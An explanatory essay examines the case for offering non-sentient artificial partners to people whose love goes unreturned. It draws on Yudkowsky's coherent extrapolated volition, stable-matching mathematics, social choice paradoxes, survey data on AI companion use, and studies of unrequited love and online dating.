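# Unreturned Love, Conflicting Desires and the Case for Artificial Partners

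## What the problem is and how artificial partners are meant to solve it

Unreturned love is love or attraction that the other person does not feel in return, or feels much less. Most people regard it as a private misfortune that only time can ease, but some writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) have treated it as a problem that technology might deal with. They propose offering anyone whose love goes unreturned an artificial partner, which is a chatbot, robot or simulated character that fills the role of a lover or close companion. They usually add that the partner should be non-sentient. It would then have no experiences, so nothing would be good or bad for it and nobody would have to worry about its welfare.

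Suppose that Anna has loved a colleague, Tomas, for three years. He knows this and likes her, but he does not love her. If Anna became rich, she could work less, move closer to him and pay for the best cosmetic surgeon in the country. Some of this might improve her chances, but Tomas could still say no. If she wanted a house instead, she could pay builders for one, whatever Tomas felt about it. Better technology has the same limit as money. A drug that altered Tomas's brain until he adored her might produce the right behaviour, and even the right feeling, but Anna wants him to prefer her while he is free not to, and the drug would remove that freedom.

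Anna has what can be called a wish to be chosen, which is a desire to be loved or preferred by another person who is free to refuse. The particular form of this wish is to be loved by a specific person, here Tomas, and the general form is to be loved by someone. Anna may well have both. If a man named Marek falls in love with her next year, her general wish comes true but her particular wish does not.

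A desire can also end in more than one way. Anna's desire is fulfilled if Tomas comes to love her, replaced if she accepts something else instead, and extinguished if she stops wanting his love. An artificial partner is not Tomas, so it can at most replace her desire for him in particular.

"Non-sentient" also needs care, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose writings supply much of the vocabulary here, uses it loosely. The summary of his 2008 post *Nonsentient Optimizers* treats "conscious", "sentient", "people", "citizens" and "subjective experiencers" as more or less interchangeable, although they differ in meaning. A mouse can presumably feel pain, but few would call it a person. A machine could likewise suffer without being a person, so "not a person" is a weaker condition than having no experiences at all.

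### Where the proposal comes from

The idea grew out of a question about very powerful AI. If a machine could give people nearly anything they wanted, what should it do when someone wants another person?

Yudkowsky's general answer is that such a machine should follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which means doing what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wants agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his "volition" is for B, so giving him A would not help him. The AI would make corrections of this kind for all of humanity, also allowing for the people we wish we were and how we would have developed together, and then act where the results agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10%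 of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need more consensus to make something specific happen than to prevent it. Where wishes diverge, it would leave the options open rather than choose a winner or force people to agree. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who agree that they do not want a runaway machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop the killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

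Love seems to be like taste in pizza toppings. Tomas might know everything about Anna, think it over for a year and still not love her, and then an AI built on CEV would have no agreed wish to act on. People who disagree about pizza can each order their own, but Anna and Tomas cannot both get what they want, because her wish is about his feelings. If the AI leaves the matter alone, Tomas gets his way and Anna does not. That is surely the right result for Tomas, but it leaves Anna as unhappy as before, even though the same AI may have cured all her illnesses.

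To avoid this problem, the AI could grant each individual's wish separately. Yudkowsky rejected that design as a starting point, mainly out of caution, though he allowed that humanity might choose it later. He argued that a collective arrangement could turn itself into an individual one but not the reverse, so if the AI started with individual wishes, any mistake the programmers made about how those wishes interact would be permanent. How wishes interact is the whole difficulty for Anna, since somebody has to decide what her wish may do to Tomas. Yudkowsky also suspected that people would want to keep affecting one another, sometimes without prior consent, and that much of human nature would disappear if they could not.

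Another solution is to give Anna a partner made for her, so that she no longer needs anything from Tomas. This idea entered the literature as a joke. Someone using the name reedspacer had remarked in an online chat that a volcano lair with "catgirls", the part-feline young women of Japanese comics and animation, would probably be a great step up in living standards for most of humanity. Yudkowsky took up the remark in 2009 and used "catgirls" to mean any non-sentient romantic partners, including catboys. He turned the joke into a test for utopias, which he named Reedspacer's Lower Bound. Under this test, anyone whose grand vision of the future would be less fun than the lair should choose the lair instead. He thought a surprising number of visions fail. He did not recommend the lair himself, and he objected to the catgirls because he thought they would disentangle people from one another.

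The test is a minimum standard, not a plan for everyone. Arbital uses the same image to argue that an AI that handed out volcano lairs because its builder liked them would be inconsiderate to everyone who did not want one. Any serious form of the proposal must therefore offer artificial partners and leave people free to turn them down.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for artificial partners has five premises.

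1. People's wishes about one another conflict, so that however rich or advanced a society becomes, it cannot satisfy them all.
2. No one may be made to love anyone.
3. Unmet wishes to be loved cause serious suffering.
4. A non-sentient artificial partner meets enough of the wish to relieve much of that suffering.
5. Such a partner wrongs no one.

Therefore, society should offer an artificial partner to anyone whose wish to be loved goes unmet.

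If people's wishes conflict and nobody may use force to resolve the conflict, some people will go without what they want even in a very well-run world. Their suffering is a reason to help them. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to show that an artificial partner is a good way to do so, because it works and harms no one.

The argument depends heavily on what "enough" means in premise 4. An artificial partner could give Anna evening conversation, sex, and someone to tell about her day, and still do nothing for her wish that a person who was free to leave had chosen to stay. How much this helps her depends on which of these she was missing, which probably varies between people and over time for the same person.

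Premise 5 requires that no harm come to the partner, its user or anyone else, including people who might otherwise have met and loved the user. The assumption that the partner is not sentient protects only the partner, and it is in tension with premise 4. A machine with no experiences cannot be exploited, but it cannot love anyone either. If its designers gave it a mind so that its love would be real, they would have created a being specifically to love one customer, and premise 2 would apply to that being as much as to Tomas.

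The conclusion also goes somewhat beyond the premises, since offering artificial partners is more than permitting them. Adults can already buy products of this kind, and someone can think the state should leave buyers alone without thinking it should supply the products or encourage their use. The premises don't compare artificial partners with anything else that might help Anna either, so a person could accept all five and still prefer to spend the money on a different remedy.

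Some critics argue that artificial partners avoid the problem instead of solving it. They can grant that Anna feels better, but they point out that nothing has changed between her and Tomas, or between her and anybody else, except that she has stopped asking. If the problem was that people who need one another often fail to suit one another, a device that lets them do without one another does not solve it. A defender can answer that the problem was Anna's suffering, which has now lessened. The two sides disagree about what the problem was, and better machines alone would not settle that.

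### How many people use AI as a companion

According to ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American Teens Have Used AI Companions, Study Finds*, users of current products can talk or text with a character whose name, gender and personality they have picked, and makers of apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi program them to form an emotional connection. Some products are robots, such as ElliQ, which reminds older adults to take their medicine and contact other people. ElliQ averages 50 interactions a day per user by its maker's count, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). The proposed artificial partner would have to do much more than these products, but turning to a machine for company is already common.

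The broadest recent evidence is a study of 15- to 22-year-olds by the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information with it. According to *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, these figures are medians across 16 countries and include anyone who had ever used AI in that way, so a single use would count. Companion use was 50% among those who used AI every day. It was 42% among young people with friends they knew only online and 26% among the rest.

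In most countries, these users most often rated the quality of AI companionship as middling, although 45% of Australian users and only 12% of Polish users rated it highly. Gault also quotes the researchers' warning that their data cannot show whether AI companionship is a substitute for human company or a complement that leaves it unchanged or adds to it. The data also cannot show whether AI companionship makes people more or less lonely.

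The sample is large, at 15,925 interviews between May and August 2026, but Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that Gallup surveyed people online in 14 of the 16 countries, without selecting them at random. Interviewers worked face to face with nationally representative samples only in Kenya and South Africa. The 33% is therefore a fair but imprecise estimate.

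*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, presents a May 2026 survey of American adults. It counts 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad category covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves, discussing feelings and seeking company when lonely. Of these users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% called the relationship more complicated than that. About 20% had turned to it when lonely. Only 9% had used it for romantic chat, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users. YouGov interviewed 4,268 people for the survey, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, so the sample includes roughly a hundred romantic users.

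Figures for younger Americans depend heavily on what the researchers asked. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection, surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 and classified 15% as engaging with AI characters in intimate, companion-like ways, as reported in The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*. A 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, found that 72% of 1,060 teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. But Harrison Dupré reports in *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better Than Real-Life Friends* that only about 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that runs from conversation practice to romance. Many of the others used them for entertainment or as a tool.

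It is also hard to say which products count as companions. A review by the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) separates companions from general-purpose AI because companies design companions to encourage attachment. Users pay little attention to the distinction. Of the adults in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Much of what people describe as friendship with a machine therefore probably takes place on software sold as an assistant. In the same survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, while one respondent wrote that AI does not care but is good at producing the feeling that it does.

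## Why people's wishes about each other cannot all be granted

The case for artificial partners starts from the premise that people's wishes about one another conflict, however rich their society becomes. These conflicts come from refusal, rivalry and mismatches between groups.

People's wishes about each other can be frustrated by refusal, which involves only two people, such as Anna and Tomas, or by rivalry, which involves three. If Adam and Bilal each want to be Dina's only partner, at least one of them will be disappointed, even if she is fond of both. Tomas might have felt differently about Anna, but no change in Dina's feelings could satisfy both men while each insists on having her to himself.

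A mismatch is a poor fit between what one group wants and what another group wants or is. In a town with 60 single men and 50 single women, all looking for one partner of the other sex, at least ten men will go without, however appealing they are. Equal numbers don't guarantee a fit either. If there are 50 of each, and 40 of the women want children but only 25 of the men do, at least 15 of those women must compromise or stay single. A matchmaker might help by looking in the next town, but that wouldn't solve the problem of someone who loves a particular person and isn't loved back.

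### An example with six people

Suppose that three men and three women, who all want one partner of the other sex, rank each other like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Dina | Eva | Fay |
| Bilal | Dina | Eva | Fay |
| Carl | Eva | Dina | Fay |
| Dina | Adam | Bilal | Carl |
| Eva | Carl | Bilal | Adam |
| Fay | Adam | Carl | Bilal |

Adam and Bilal both want Dina most, and Dina and Fay both want Adam most, so no arrangement gives everyone a first choice. A more modest goal is a stable matching, in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners they have. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, showed how to find one. Each man without a partner proposes to the woman he likes best among those he has not yet asked. Each woman provisionally keeps the best offer so far and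 turns down the rest. They repeat this until everyone has a partner.

1. Adam and Bilal propose to Dina, and Carl proposes to Eva. Dina keeps Adam and rejects Bilal. Eva keeps Carl.
2. Bilal proposes to Eva, who prefers Carl and rejects him.
3. Bilal proposes to Fay, who has no other offer and accepts.

Adam is now with Dina, Carl with Eva and Bilal with Fay. Four people have their first choice and two have their last. If the women propose instead, Fay asks Adam and then Carl, who both turn her down, and she still ends up with Bilal.

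No other stable matching exists. Adam and Dina rank each other first, and so do Carl and Eva. In *Sequences of the Stable Matching Problem*, Borodin, Duncan and colleagues (2024) call such pairs soulmates and point out that every stable matching must keep them together, because otherwise they would leave their partners for each other. Only Bilal and Fay remain, and they rank each other last. Borodin and colleagues call such a pair a "hell-pair" and note that a stable matching can still include one.

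A planner who ignored stability could achieve a slightly better total score. Suppose a first choice counts as one point, a second as two and a third as three, so lower totals are better. The stable matching scores 10. Pairing Bilal with Dina and Adam with Fay, and leaving Carl with Eva, scores 9, the lowest total of the six possible pairings. Bilal and Fay get their first choices, Dina gets her second and only Adam gets his last. But Adam and Dina would rather be with each other, so the planner would have to keep them apart by force. Even then, Bilal would have Dina's company but she would still prefer Adam, so if Bilal wants her to choose him, his wish would not be granted.

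### What happens with larger numbers

A made-up example with six people cannot show how common such disappointments are. Mathematicians usually study this by imagining n men and n women whose rankings are random and independent, so that one person's taste gives no clue to anyone else's.

In such a population, a given man and a given woman each rank the other first with probability 1/n, so they are mutual first choices with probability 1/n². There are n² possible couples, so the expected number of mutual first choices is n² × 1/n² = 1, whether there are ten people on each side or ten million. In a large population, the chance that no couple are mutual first choices is about 37%. For any one person, the chance that their favourite ranks them first in return is 1 in n.

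The same model shows how much of this is due to rivalry. Suppose that the women would accept any man who asked. With 1,000 people on each side, about 368 of the women would be nobody's first choice, because the probability that all 1,000 men rank someone else above a given woman is (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368. At most about 632 men could then have their favourite, and rivalry alone would disappoint the rest. If each woman must also rank the man first, the expected number of men who get their favourite falls to one.

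People can be happy without a mutual first choice, and a stable matching gives most of them a much better result than these figures suggest. When the men propose, they get on average about their ln n-th choice (ln is the natural logarithm), and the women get about their n/ln n-th. For n = 1,000, that means the 7th choice for the men and the 145th for the women. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) reports averages of 7.4 and 137.3 from simulated markets of this size. If the women propose, the results are reversed.

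Pittel (2024) recounts the counting argument behind the logarithm in *On constrained matchings, stable under random preferences*. Once a woman has received a proposal, she always has a partner, so the process ends when the last woman receives her first proposal. If k women have had a proposal, the next proposal reaches a new woman with probability at least (n − k)/n, so the average wait for a new woman is at most n/(n − k) proposals. These average waits add up to at most n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) proposals, or about 7.5 per man when n is 1,000. Each man works down his list from the top, so the number of proposals he makes is also the rank of the woman he marries.

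The women do worse because they choose only among the men who ask them. A woman receives about seven offers on average, and the best of seven men drawn at random from 1,000 comes about 125th on her list. Some women receive only one or two offers, which makes the women's average result worse.

In a stable matching, a woman who marries her 137th choice prefers 136 other men to her husband, and each of them prefers his own wife to her. So many preferences can go unreturned even when everyone is married. Her husband is still in the top seventh of her list, but that proportion improves very slowly as the population grows. Ashlagi and colleagues calculate that people on the proposing side get partners in the top 1% of their lists, on average, when there are about 600 people on each side. For the other side to do as well, there would have to be about 2.68 × 10^43 people on each side.

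These results assume equal numbers of men and women. Adding or removing even one person can abruptly change other people's prospects. With 1,000 men and 1,001 women, the men get on average their 7th choice and the women who marry get their 145th, and it no longer matters who proposes. The extra woman, who ends up single, would accept any man, so a matching is stable only if every man prefers his wife to her. That is likely only in matchings that suit the men. If there are 5% more women than men, the men get roughly their third choice, and the women who marry do only about twice as well as they would with a husband drawn at random. With 1,000 men and 999 women, the women have the advantage instead.

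### How real attraction differs from the model

Real people break nearly all of these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help and sometimes in ways that make matters worse.

Most people consider only a few candidates. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, studied markets with about n people on each side, each of whom ranks only about d others. If d is well below (ln n)², which is 48 for n = 1,000, a small difference in size between the two sides hardly matters, and both sides get about their √d-th choice. But by the paper's rough formula, n × e^(−√d) people on each side stay single. With 1,000 people on each side and lists of 25, the average person would get about their fifth choice, and about seven on each side would find nobody.

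Kanoria and colleagues also studied real admissions data from a large American city, where nearly 75,000 applicants sought 73,000 high-school places. Adding or removing up to 20,000 applicants changed the results only gradually. School admissions differ from marriage, but Ashlagi and colleagues cite two studies of marriage in which outcomes favoured the scarcer sex. The abrupt effect of one extra person is probably an artefact of the model, though being scarce does seem to be an advantage.

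People also agree, to some extent, about who is attractive. Wang (2026), in *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences*, proved that as a population grows without limit, people are matched with partners of similar popularity if their tastes agree even slightly. Neither the proposing side nor the scarcer side then has an advantage, so Wang calls independent random tastes a "knife-edge" case. But both sides do badly. Because everyone competes for the same few people, each person gets on average a partner from the middle of their list, or about the 500th choice out of 1,000. In small populations the change is more gradual. Ashlagi and colleagues simulated 40 women and between 20 and 60 men, and found that the scarcer side's advantage shrank bit by bit as tastes converged.

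Attraction may also be partly mutual, which would allow many more wishes to be granted. In the extreme case, each man and woman like each other equally, and the strength of their liking is otherwise random. With n men and n women, a couple are mutual first choices if their shared score is the highest of the 2n − 1 scores that involve either of them. The probability of this is 1/(2n − 1), so the expected number of such couples is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With 1,000 people on each side, there would be about 500 such couples, compared with an average of one if each person's liking were random and independent of everyone else's. Real populations presumably lie somewhere between these two cases, and only measurements of attraction can show where.

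The basic model also assumes that everyone prefers any partner to none, but Tomas may well prefer being single to being with Anna. It also requires two separate groups, with each person seeking a partner from the other group. Suppose four women are looking for female partners. Gina prefers Hana to Iris, Hana prefers Iris to Gina, Iris prefers Gina to Hana, and all three rank Jo last. Whoever is paired with Jo can always tempt one of the other two away from her partner, so no stable matching exists.

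### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

Matching theory predicts which couples will form. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision about which outcome a society should regard as best. In social choice theory, a conflict can arise from the wishes of only two people, even if everyone respects everyone else's rights.

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an example loosely based on Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Trial by Jury*. As *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism* (Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles, 2004) describes it, Angelina would most like to marry Edwin. Her second choice is to marry the judge, who is willing, and her last is to stay single. Edwin would most like both of them to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her happily married to the judge.

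1. Either both stay single or Angelina marries Edwin. Nobody may force Edwin to marry, so his preference decides, and staying single is better.
2. Either Angelina marries the judge or both stay single. Her marriage to another man is no business of Edwin's, so her preference decides, and marrying the judge is better.
3. Angelina marries either Edwin or the judge. She and Edwin both prefer that she marry Edwin, and there seems to be no reason to overrule them when they agree, so marrying Edwin is better.

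Under the society's principles, staying single is better than marrying Edwin, marrying Edwin is better than marrying the judge, and marrying the judge is better than staying single. Whichever option the society picks, another is better by those same principles.

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for choosing between outcomes can guarantee a best option if it must work for any set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. Geist (2009) summarises the theorem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*.

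The proof is short. Suppose that one person prefers x to y and y to z, and has the final say between x and y. Another prefers y to z and z to x, and has the final say between x and z. Their rights place x above y and z above x, while both prefer y to z, so the ranking goes round in a circle. If x is staying single, y is marrying Edwin and z is marrying the judge, these are exactly Edwin's and Angelina's preferences. (The proof has two further cases, for people whose private matters overlap completely or not at all.)

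There are several ways to resolve the cycle. Barrett and colleagues observe that it comes from considering only two outcomes at a time. When all three are available, Edwin knows that Angelina will marry the judge if he refuses her, so he offers to marry her, she accepts, and they violate nobody's rights. The economist Julian Blau suggested in 1975 that society might disregard their agreement because Edwin's motive is unethical, in which case Angelina should marry the judge. A third approach, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura traces to a remark by the philosopher Robert Nozick, defines rights by what people may do and doesn't use them to rank outcomes. Edwin may refuse Angelina, she may accept the judge, and the outcome is whatever results from their choices.

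The third approach seems to suit love best, since the right to refuse someone is a right to do something, not a judgment about how the world should be. This approach removes the contradiction, but people can still be disappointed, because rights determine who makes each decision without ensuring that anybody's wish comes true. If Edwin follows his feelings and refuses Angelina, she marries the judge, although both of them would have preferred her to marry Edwin.

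### Nozick's last couple

Nozick also considered the people whom everyone else passes over. In his 1974 example, 26 women and 26 men all want to marry, and everyone ranks the other sex in the same order. From most to least desirable, the women are A to Z and the men are A′ to Z′. A and A′ marry, since each is the other's favourite. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but both are taken, so B and B′ marry each other. This continues down to Z and Z′, who can marry each other or nobody. Only two of the 52 people get their first choice, and if everyone marries, the average spouse ranks 13.5 out of 26.

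Nozick claims that Z still marries voluntarily. Other people have reduced her options to one man she does not much want, but they had a right to marry whom they liked. In his view, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. He applies the same reasoning to a worker who must take a bad job or starve.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this definition has absurd results. If a state rightly keeps a murderer in prison, his jailers are within their rights, so by this definition nobody forces him to stay there. Whether someone is forced seems to depend on what else they could do, not on whether the people who limited their options acted wrongly.

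A defender of Nozick could give up the word "voluntary" and still insist that nobody has wronged Z, because A′ did not owe her a marriage. That seems right, and it supports the premise that no one may be made to love anyone. But a person can be badly off without having been wronged, as earthquake victims are, and other people may still have reason to help. Z and Z′ also show that someone can have a partner without being that partner's choice, since each knows that the other would have preferred any of 25 other people.

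### Whether wishes about other people should count

A more radical reply is that wishes like Anna's should not count at all, because they are about somebody else's life. This reply usually rests on a distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) examines at length. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and an external preference is about what other people should get. A white applicant may want a law school to exclude black students because the policy improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. Dworkin argued that a society which adds up preferences should ignore the external ones. Otherwise a person's prospects would depend partly on how much others liked or respected them, and he thought this incompatible with treating everyone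 as equals.

The rule resolves Edwin's case by not counting his feelings about Angelina's marriage to the judge. He is single whether she marries the judge or nobody, so he no longer has a reason to marry her just to prevent that marriage. He and Angelina then no longer agree that she should marry him, so the cycle disappears and she marries the judge.

Anna's wish is harder to classify because she wants something for herself, but that thing is a feeling of Tomas's. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good", and that on a broad enough definition every external preference is also a personal one. To keep the two apart, Dworkin may have counted only a person's own sensory or physical experiences as goods. On that definition, pleasant evenings with a partner would be a good for Anna, but being chosen by Tomas would not.

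The rule discards too much, although it would help the case for giving her an artificial partner, since the only part of her wish it discards is the part no machine can meet. A mother wants her son to be safe, and if only her own experiences counted, falsely believing that he is safe would be just as good for her as his being safe.

Dworkin's reasons for the rule do not clearly apply to Anna either. He described counting external preferences as double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting, and Chang agrees that Dworkin's description assumes what he needed to prove. A better reason is that some external preferences, such as a Nazi's, rest on the belief that people do not matter equally, so a theory founded on equal concern cannot consistently promote them. Anna's love for Tomas does not rest on that belief. The economist John Harsanyi at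 first proposed to exclude only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, and to keep people's special concern for family and friends. That version would probably exclude Edwin's wish and keep Anna's, although Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's broader rule.

Rivalry would remain under either version. Bilal's wish to have Dina to himself is partly about Adam, but mainly about the kind of relationship Bilal wants. Chang argues that preferences about one's own life should count even when they rest on views about other people. If a government ignored Anna's wish completely, she would still be unhappy, and her unhappiness counts even on the narrowest definition because it is her own experience.

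### Why abundance does not help

More goods would not resolve these conflicts. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which advanced AI has made human labour unnecessary and people can reshape human nature. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, replies that even there people could not have everything they wanted. They would still compete for positional goods, such as first place in a contest, which one person can have only if others do not. And no one could control the others without being a despot. Bostrom discusses both limits, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underplays them.

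Both limits apply to love. Only one person can be Dina's favourite, so her preference is a positional good, and Anna could guarantee Tomas's love only by controlling him. Schwitzgebel is more concerned with competition for resources. He argues that any beings or machines that reproduce faster than they die will multiply exponentially until they run into resource limits, because even a civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light has finite energy. A future society might prevent this, though he would expect such a society to be unstable. But wishes about other people would conflict even if resources were infinite, because Adam and Bilal could both still want Dina.

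Abundance could do more about mismatches, since free travel and a worldwide matching service would let people choose among millions. But a larger pool also contains more people they would have liked better than the partner they get. When Ashlagi and colleagues simulated matching 1,000 men with 1,001 women, the men got about their 7th choice on average. With a million men and one more woman than men, they got about their 14th. That is a much higher position relative to the number of women available, but the men had, on average, about twice as many women they preferred and could not have.

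The power to reshape human nature might help in a different way. Anna could alter herself to stop wanting Tomas, but this would remove her wish without granting it. Tomas could alter himself to love her, and if nobody had pressured him, she could reasonably say that he had chosen her. But he would have to want this change, and he may see no reason to make it if he doesn't already love her.

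## How common unreturned love and unequal attraction are

The case for artificial partners depends on the claims that many people's wishes to be loved go unmet and that this causes serious suffering. Unreturned love is extremely common, but much of it is mild, and the person loved often never finds out.

### How often love goes unreturned

The most detailed count comes from a questionnaire completed by 153 high-school and 165 university students, aged 21 on average. They listed the initials of everyone they had loved in the previous two years, sorted them into six categories, and rated the strength of each feeling from 1 to 7.

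| Kind of love | Students with at least one | Average number per student | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crush on a celebrity or other stranger | 48% | 0.88 | 4.90 |
| Secret crush on someone they knew | 63% | 1.19 | 5.15 |
| Unsuccessful pursuit | 36% | 0.51 | 5.54 |
| Longing for a former partner | 40% | 0.51 | 6.12 |
| Relationship in which they loved more | 57% | 0.73 | 6.04 |
| Equal love | 70% | 0.84 | 6.36 |

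88% of the students had at least one unreturned love, and unreturned loves outnumbered equal ones by more than four to one. But more than half of the unreturned loves were for strangers or people who did not know they were loved, so in those cases nobody had rejected the student. Unsuccessful pursuits, the category closest to Anna's love for Tomas, were less common than equal love.

Counting loves also gives too much weight to short ones. Unsuccessful pursuits that had ended lasted about 10 months on average, and equal loves about 21. At the time of the survey, the average student had 0.59 unreturned loves and 0.33 equal ones, a ratio of less than two to one. Just over a quarter of the students in an equal relationship also had an unreturned love, so having a partner does not always stop people from wanting someone else.

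These answers come from only one person in each pair. A student may have called a love equal when the partner would have called it unequal, or the reverse.

Other researchers asked different questions and got lower figures. Hill, Blakemore and Drumm reported in 1997 that young men recalled an average of 3.06 unreturned loves and 2.26 mutual ones, while young women recalled 1.62 and 2.50. In *Unrequited love* (1993), Wotman, Stillwell and Baumeister defined unrequited love as an attraction that the other person did not feel equally. Everyday Feminism gives their sample as 155 people, 98% of whom had been on at least one side of such an attraction. Over five years, the students in the study reported an average of 3.66 casual attractions of this kind and 1.86 moderate ones, but only 1.07 powerful ones.

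### How far attraction is mutual

In the matching models, far more people can have their first choice if attraction is mutual than if people's tastes are independent of one another. Speed-dating gives some idea of where real people lie between these extremes, because participants rate everyone they meet.

In *Selective Versus Unselective Romantic Desire* (2007), Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues arranged four-minute dates for 156 students, who each met 9 to 13 people of the other sex. After each date, both students rated their desire for the other on a nine-point scale.

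A high rating can have several causes. If Anna gives Tomas 8 out of 9, she may like most men, most women may like him, or she may like him in particular. To separate these causes, the researchers adjusted each rating for how much the rater liked others in general and how much others in general liked the person rated. The remainder measured the rater's unique desire for that person.

The correlation between two people's unique desire for each other was 0.14, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose these feelings follow a bell curve and Anna's unique desire for Tomas is in the top tenth. His desire for her then has about a 60% chance of being above average, compared with 50% if there were no connection, and about a 15% chance of being in the top tenth, compared with 10%. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because four-minute impressions are imprecise,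 which tends to push a correlation towards zero. Even so, attraction at a first meeting seems much closer to independent than to mutual.

Students who desired others more in general tended to be desired less themselves. The correlation was −0.41, and it stayed negative after the researchers allowed for physical attractiveness. Their dates seemed to notice that they were unselective, which may explain the result, although the evidence for this explanation was weaker. Eastwick and colleagues suggest that people want to feel special even in the first few minutes of a romantic encounter.

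Being particularly liked by someone at a speed-dating event had little effect on whether a person became interested in them later. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating and romantic interest* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) combined three speed-dating studies that followed people for days or weeks afterwards. It measured each connection as an odds ratio, where 1 means no connection. For a person's later romantic interest in a match, the ratio was 2.45 for the match's general popularity, 1.75 for the person's own unique desire for the match at the event, and 1.24 for the match's unique desire for them. The match's unique desire also made it more likely that the two would meet or write to each other, with a ratio of 1.47.

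Popularity has a strong effect, so people partly want the same partners, which makes rivalry worse. But *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a 2025 study of dating profiles, describes attraction as depending more on the particular pair than on anyone's general appeal. The balance probably varies with the setting and with how much people know about each other.

### Aiming higher

People also tend to pursue partners who are more in demand than they are. *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (Bruch and Newman, 2018) analysed a month of first messages between men and women on a dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. It ranked users by how many messages they received, giving more weight to messages from users who were in demand themselves. On average, men wrote to women ranked 26% higher than themselves, and women wrote to men ranked 23% higher.

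If everyone did this, a man in the middle of the ranking would write to a woman about three-quarters of the way up, and she would write to men near the top. Women more desirable than the man writing to them replied at most 21% of the time, and men were more than twice as likely to hear back from women less desirable than themselves. Still, users most commonly wrote to someone of about the same rank, and hardly anyone wrote mainly to people far below them.

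Part of this gap arises because the researchers measured desirability by how many messages people received, which means the average message will go to someone fairly desirable. In *It takes two to tango*, Topinkova and Diviak (2025) checked for this effect in data from a Czech dating app by shuffling the recipients at random. In Brno, the women men actually chose were three times as far above the men's own level as the randomly assigned women were, and in Prague they were five times as far above it. Women chose men slightly less popular than themselves. But the app had about four men for every woman in Brno and three in Prague, so most women received far more attention than most men.

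On this app, 27% of expressions of interest in Brno and 38% in Prague were mutual. These figures count each accepted approach twice, once in each direction, so people accepted only about 16% of first approaches in Brno and 23% in Prague.

Such numbers partly reflect who joins an app. Bruch and Newman (2019) found that American online dating divides into smaller markets by age and ethnicity, and that the younger markets have a higher ratio of men to women than the older ones. A young man who gets no replies may be in a market with too few women, so his results now may not predict his chances at 40.

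The apps may also make the imbalance worse. *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which men and women follow the same rule. Each user is comfortable with a certain number of new contacts and expects other people to start some of them. If men start out sending slightly more messages than women, they receive fewer than they expected and send even more to make up for it, while incoming messages fill up the women's time.

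In the simplest version of the model, a small initial gap grows by a factor of (2s − Z)/|2s − 1|. Here s is the expected number of incoming contacts and Z is the number each user handles at the start, both as a share of the number they are comfortable with. If s is 0.6 and Z is 0.2, the gap grows fivefold. The model has not been fitted to data and cannot explain why men send more messages in the first place, but it shows that one-sided pursuit can grow without any change in how much people want each other.

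### Why first impressions overstate the problem

Sending a message or swiping takes almost no effort, so a lack of response is weak evidence of an unmet wish to be loved. The average user in Prague expressed interest in about 16 people in a month, and presumably was not hurt each time someone didn't respond. Bruch and Newman also expect competition to be fiercer online than offline, since people with many potential partners can turn more of them down.

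They add that people may agree most about who is attractive early in courtship, when they know little about one another. If tastes diverge as people get to know each other, fewer will compete for the same partners. Early attraction can also rest on mistakes. In *Who Did I Swipe On?*, people were less likely to choose someone whose profile they had read accurately, perhaps because they pay less attention to details when they find someone attractive.

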